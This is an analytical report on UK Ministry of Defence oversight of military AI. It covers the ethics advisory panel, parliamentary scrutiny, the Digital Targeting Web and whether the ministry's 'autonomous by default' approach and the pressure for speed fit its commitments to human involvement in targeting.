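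The panel met in February 2025 and not again until 3 December. Between those meetings, the government published its Strategic Defence Review and announced the Digital Targeting Web, a network for finding and attacking targets. Ministers most needed the panel's advice on this project, although officials may have consulted members informally.

The Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) record that members asked to meet more often, and that the chair's secretariat promised a plan for regular meetings. Officials wanted ideas for a new version of the ministry's responsible AI policy, and some members wanted more attention in it to the ethical risks of not using AI. The discussion also covered the risk that AI could narrow people's opportunities to influence what a system does, and the need for ways to disagree with the machine.

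Richard Moyes of Article 36 attended, and so did Nick Colosimo, a senior technologist at BAE Systems, which hopes to sell the ministry Brontanax. Hearing from both a campaigner and a manufacturer is useful for a panel. The terms of reference require members to declare conflicts of interest, and the ministry is supposed to publish the declarations.

No minutes of a later meeting appear to be public, which fits reports that the panel has not met since. Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* says the ministry has replaced the panel with an "AI Expert Advisory Group", which may explain the lack of meetings. Whether this weakens scrutiny depends on the new group's remit and on whether critics such as Moyes still have a seat.

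### What Parliament asked for

In its December 2023 report, *Proceed with Caution*, the House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems examined how the ministry buys, tests and accounts for these weapons, as well as definitions and treaties. It found the ministry's buying process especially poor at handling software and data, and said fixing it might take revolutionary change. It wanted standards for testing autonomous weapons, covering the quality of data and the way people and machines work together. It also wanted ministers to give Parliament enough time and information to examine the policy, and warned them not to use secrecy to avoid accountability.

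The ministry's record is mixed. It launched a new procurement model in February 2024 that aimed to deliver digital projects within three years. It also published JSP 936, which contains many duties but sets no pass marks for testing.

The committee also asked the ministry to publish the ethics panel's terms of reference and minutes, and to widen the panel's remit to cover the use of AI in autonomous weapons. The ministry has published both, although the original terms said the minutes would stay private. The December 2025 meeting also discussed AI in targeting. However, the panel no longer meets, so widening its remit would make little difference.

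Ministers conceded least on Parliament's role. Britain does not publish its Article 36 reviews, so MPs and peers have to take the ministry's word that a weapon passed. The Lords committee pointed out that established ways exist to show parliamentarians sensitive material. For instance, a small group could read a review in private without revealing anything to an enemy.

Parliament also has difficulty finding out who is responsible. At a Commons hearing, the chair named seven bodies that were trying to coordinate AI in defence. Paul Lincoln, then second permanent secretary, told the Lords that he had "overall responsibility to Ministers" for carrying out the AI strategy. Under JSP 936, the holder of that post also approves the most serious ethical risks. By December 2025, after the defence reforms, the ministry had not confirmed who would chair the ethics panel, a job it had previously given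 to the second permanent secretary.

The Commons Defence Committee has since been more concerned with speed. In its January 2025 report, *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence*, the committee found a gap between the ministry's rhetoric about AI and its actions, and pressed the ministry to improve its skills, data and digital infrastructure. That criticism is fair, but it pushes the ministry in a different direction from the Lords report. Fielding an AI system quickly, with little evidence that it is safe, might satisfy the Defence Committee but alarm the Lords committee.

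### How the Digital Targeting Web would work

The Digital Targeting Web is the hardest current test of the policy. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, or POST, describes it in a May 2026 briefing as a series of connected systems, not a single technology. It would link three things across the armed forces:

- sensors, such as radars, satellites and drones
- "deciders", who judge what the sensors have found and choose a response
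- "effectors", which include missiles, aircraft, jammers and cyber weapons.

POST describes a Royal Navy ship that detects drones approaching a British base on an island. The ship destroys some of them, and its data on the rest goes automatically to a nearby headquarters, where people confirm the threat and order an RAF jet to shoot them down. In another example, a radar detects a suspected tank, a drone confirms it, and the system matches the tank to the best weapon nearby, which could be an armed drone.

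POST describes the Web as a "decision support system for human operators", so people make the decisions and software helps them. General Sir Richard Barrons, who co-wrote the Strategic Defence Review, described a larger role for the software when he spoke to MPs in July 2026. According to Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026), he said he would rather call it the "digital kill web". He said AI would manage the data, "supervised by clever people", and the system's work would include ranking targets and allocating them to weapons.

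Ranking and allocation matter a great deal. If the software lists 40 targets and the staff have time to examine only ten, its ranking largely decides which ten they consider. The staff may study those ten carefully without learning that the 11th was more important.

The government announced about £1 billion for the Web in 2025, and the 2026 investment plan raised that to £1.8 billion up to 2030, six times the budget for Storm Fighter. Drone Wars UK says the ministry expects to spend £17 billion on the Web and its wider digital network between 2030 and 2035.

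The government promised a first version of the Digital Targeting Web in 2026 and the Web itself in 2027. In an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Military Intelligence* (2026), Luke Pollard said the first version would digitise selected targeting processes, which is much less than a network that directs attacks. The Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank in London, assessed progress that November. Its paper *The UK's Digital Targeting Web* credits the project with "strong foundations" but finds gaps in putting its ambitions into practice. It recommends testing the connections at a realistic scale and giving the project's leaders more authority.

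### Which decisions would reach a Storm Fighter?

The Web could change the human role in a drone attack even if the drone itself stayed the same. In POST's island example, the headquarters orders a piloted jet to fire. The pilot may notice something the headquarters missed, such as a civilian aircraft behind the target, and can query the order. If the same order went to a Storm Fighter, the headquarters staff might be the last people to consider the attack. A Typhoon pilot supervising the drone could also check the order, but only if it passed through the cockpit.

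The 2022 policy statement may also have a gap. Its rule applies to weapons that identify, select and attack targets. In the Web, one program might identify a radar, another might select it for attack, and a drone might fire at it. No single machine would have done all three, so a team could claim that the rule did not apply to any of them.

That would be a poor reading, because the rule is meant to keep people involved in the attack, and civilians near the radar are in the same danger however many computers share the work. JSP 936 is also harder to avoid, because it covers decision aids as well as weapons and requires teams to consider how AI systems interact. But the ministry could remove the doubt by stating that the 2022 rule applies to the whole chain from sensor to weapon.

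The ethics panel discussed a similar problem in December 2025. Alex Blanchard of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute explained that AI which recommends targets causes harm only if a person believes a wrong recommendation and acts on it. The most important question is therefore whether users can challenge, correct or ignore the output. The panel then noted that AI used earlier in the process could have an "invisible" influence on later decisions. It suggested that future doctrine could cover how to track the AI systems behind a decision and how people had checked them.

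In a Storm Fighter attack, this would let the person approving the shot see that one program had identified the radar from a satellite picture, that another had estimated the danger to civilians, and when a person had last checked either of them.

### "Autonomous by default, human by exception"

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism has reported on slides, released in November 2026, that describe the Web as "autonomous by default, human by exception". This sounds like the opposite of the ministry's public position that human involvement is the rule. Whether it conflicts with the policy depends on what the network would do by default.

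| What happens unless a person steps in | Does it fit British policy? |
|---|---|
| Software combines reports from several sensors | Yes, because it attacks nothing |
| Software ranks targets and proposes weapons, but nothing fires without approval | Yes, if the person has the time and information to refuse |
| Software orders the destruction of incoming missiles, within limits that people have set | Probably, because it resembles the ministry's example of a ship |
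| Software orders attacks on listed types of target in a set area for a set time | Unclear, because the policy has no threshold for size, time or danger to civilians |
| Software orders attacks of every kind unless someone objects | No, because one default for every case cannot be "context-appropriate" |

These verdicts are inferences. The third and fourth rows show that limits set in advance could make the slogan consistent with the 2022 policy statement, at least for some targets. A commander who had set tight limits would still be involved, even if the network requested human input only in unusual cases.

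The slogan "autonomous by default" fits the spirit of the policy less well. The ministry promised to judge case by case how much human involvement a weapon needs, which means considering the target and its surroundings before deciding what people should do. A team that starts from the slogan has already chosen autonomy and needs a reason to depart from it.

However, a phrase on a slide does not override JSP 936, and engineers often use "autonomous" for routine data processing. Although the slides are good evidence of an attitude, they are therefore poor evidence that the ministry has breached its policy. The ministry could settle the question by publishing a list of steps the Web may complete without a person's approval.

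Ministers may be loosening the policy. The Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* reports that some officials want human involvement in choosing targets to become optional. Al Carns, the armed forces minister, told the newspaper that there must be a human in the loop, but also an ability to "take the human out of the loop when required". The 2022 policy already allows this in some cases, because it accepts preset limits in place of live supervision. If ministers made all human involvement optional, they would be abandoning the policy rather than breaching it.

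### How good would the exceptions have to be?

Having software refer only doubtful targets to people is appealing because it would require far fewer staff. RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* mentions a European general who wants to identify 3,000 targets a day. If a person spent ten minutes on each, the work would take 500 hours a day, or about 63 people working eight-hour shifts. If the software referred only the most doubtful 5%, three or four people could do the work.

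The other 2,850 targets would get no individual human check. Suppose 1% of the 3,000 are mistakes, such as a school recorded as a barracks. If the software is no better than chance at flagging its own mistakes, people would see only one or two of the 30. "Human by exception" is therefore safe only if the software can flag the cases where it is likely to be wrong.

An attack in Iran shows why this is difficult. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, an American missile strike hit a primary school in Minab and killed at least 157 people, most of them children. The building had once been part of a neighbouring military site, but a wall had separated the two for at least nine years. Drone Wars UK cites a Bloomberg investigation in which unnamed officials said that some American staff had relied too much on Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system made by Palantir,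 and that some had expected it to flag out-of-date information.

The Pentagon has not published its own findings, and Palantir says that people remain responsible for choosing and approving targets, so the strike is not proof that AI caused the deaths. But if the record listed the building as military, a network that referred only doubtful cases to people might have treated it as an ordinary target and not referred it.

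According to the same investigation, Palantir added a function to Maven after the strike that rechecks the underlying intelligence for facts that would rule a target out. That is a sensible use of AI, and the Web could use a similar check to cancel attacks. The check would be more convincing if it drew on a separate source, such as a recent satellite picture, instead of rereading the record that contained the mistake.

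### Do safeguards have to slow an attack down?

The Web's core team has a principle that "assurance, legalities, ethics and security must accelerate tempo, not constrain it". RUSI's researchers thought this "fundamentally misunderstands the purpose of safeguards", which take time because they add steps, UK Defence Journal reports. They compared it to expecting friction to speed up a moving object.

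The project team has a partial defence. If lawyers agree a list of protected buildings in peacetime, nobody has to research each one during a battle. A pilot who knows exactly what the rules allow may also decide faster than one who has to ask. Such preparation can make an attack quicker and safer. But facts can change between the preparation and the attack, as happened with the Minab school, and a person or machine has to spend time checking them. The words "must accelerate" rule out a safeguard that adds 30 seconds, even if it is worth having.

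RUSI's researchers also found that some of the practitioners who would use the Web thought strict legal and ethical checks were an unacceptable risk when Britain's enemies did not feel bound by them. This suggests that the ministry cannot assume that everyone who works with the Web shares the aims of JSP 936, though it does not mean that British forces would break the law.

RUSI's researchers do not oppose faster decisions, and they argue that in a large war, mid-level or even junior commanders will have to authorise most strikes. In their view, ministers and officials who could spend weeks on a single counter-terrorism operation will have to delegate or become "more precise in the parameters they set out for targeting". Ministers and officials will also have to accept political responsibility for civilian deaths that they could not personally have prevented. No minister could approve each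 shot by a Storm Fighter, so the realistic choice may be between approval by a junior officer and limits preset by a senior one.

Fujitsu, Leonardo, Systematic and Thales, which all sell technology to armed forces, supported this research. Leonardo is also building Tempest. RUSI says it kept its independence, and a company trying to sell its technology would be unlikely to ask for criticism of the Web's own principles.

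### The case for speed, and its critics

The government argues that Britain has to be able to find and hit targets faster than Russia to deter it. Ministers want the Web to improve British forces' ability to fight by 2030, around when NATO fears Russia could be ready to attack. The Ministry of Defence's *Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026) says that sharing data on a large scale will let British forces "act faster than our adversaries". The argument has some support from Ukraine, whose government claims, according to POST, that its own digital system, DELTA, supported up to 2,000 successful strikes a day in 2025.

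This is a serious argument, because a small force that takes an hour to pass a target from a satellite to an aircraft will miss mobile launchers, which may then kill British soldiers or civilians in allied cities. A slow process can also lead to worse decisions if commanders have to act on old information. But RUSI's researchers note that neither the strikes on Iran nor those on Gaza, both historic in speed and scale, can yet be called a strategic victory. Counting targets is also easier than showing that hitting them changes what an enemy does.

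Drone Wars UK thinks the ministry should resist the rush altogether. It calculates that if forces strike 1,000 targets a day, a 1% failure rate could mean ten incidents a day that harm civilians. The ministry could answer that people without AI also make mistakes, perhaps more. But if AI halved the error rate and allowed three times as many strikes, the number of mistaken strikes would still rise by half.

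Action on Armed Violence, a charity that studies the harm done by explosive weapons, is most concerned about accountability. Its director, Iain Overton, was among the campaigners quoted in the Morning Star's *MoD's £1bn AI spend could make violence ‘more opaque, less accountable’* (2025) when the government announced the Web. In *Britain's military AI revolution* (2026), Overton attributed doubts about human control to secrecy, weak safeguards and reliance on private contractors. The following month, in *Autonomous military targeting* (2026), he added the ministry's failure to record civilian harm to these causes.

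That last criticism is the most useful because it affects whether the policy can work. JSP 936 requires users to monitor whether an AI system performs acceptably and to withdraw it if it does not. If the RAF does not find out who its weapons have killed, it cannot know whether a new targeting system makes more mistakes than the old one. For years the ministry acknowledged only one civilian death from its air campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, a figure that monitoring groups found implausible. RUSI's researchers noted that the ministry itself had recently identified weaknesses in its policies for reducing civilian harm.

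Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, has a more basic objection to such systems. Schwarz argues that people who work inside a fast technological system adapt to its pace and categories, and become less able to make their own moral judgements. On this view, adding an approval button would not restore human control, because the person pressing it would already see the world as a list of targets. This is difficult to test, and a disciplined headquarters with time to think might resist the effect. But the ethics panel had a similar concern in December 2025, when it discussed whether human judgement could gradually become secondary to what the technology requires.

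### Breach or missing evidence?

Two other parts of the ministry's record are hard to assess from outside. Taskforce RAID, which the ministry set up to speed up its adoption of AI, has £100 million and, according to Drone Wars UK, exemptions from "standard financial and procedural controls". These exemptions may cover only spending approvals, or they may also cover some of the checks in JSP 936. Drone Wars UK also compiled a list of 26 British military AI programmes, and the ministry refused to give it any details of three of them, the RAF's Deep Thought, Omnia and Organon.

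Secrecy about a programme's abilities is often justified, but most of the evidence needed to judge compliance would not reveal them.

| Commitment | What is publicly known | What would settle the question |
|---|---|---|
| Appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer in every major organisation | The ministry reports that it has done so | An independent check of the officers' statements |
| Review JSP 936 at least every two years | No result appears to be public, although the deadline was November 2026 | A dated note of the review and its outcome |
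| Send the most serious ethical risks to senior officials | The ministry has not published any weapon's rating | The number of projects at each rating, and how many officials refused |
| Keep people appropriately involved in weapons that choose targets | There is no published case of a British attack that broke this rule, but the slides raise doubts about the Web | A list of the steps that the Web may complete without approval |
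| Obtain outside advice on AI ethics | The panel met twice in 2025, and the ministry has reportedly replaced it | The new group's remit, members and minutes |

The ministry has come closest to breaking a commitment over its ethics panel. It says on its web page that the panel meets "several times a year", which was at best loosely true in 2025 and appears to be untrue in 2026.
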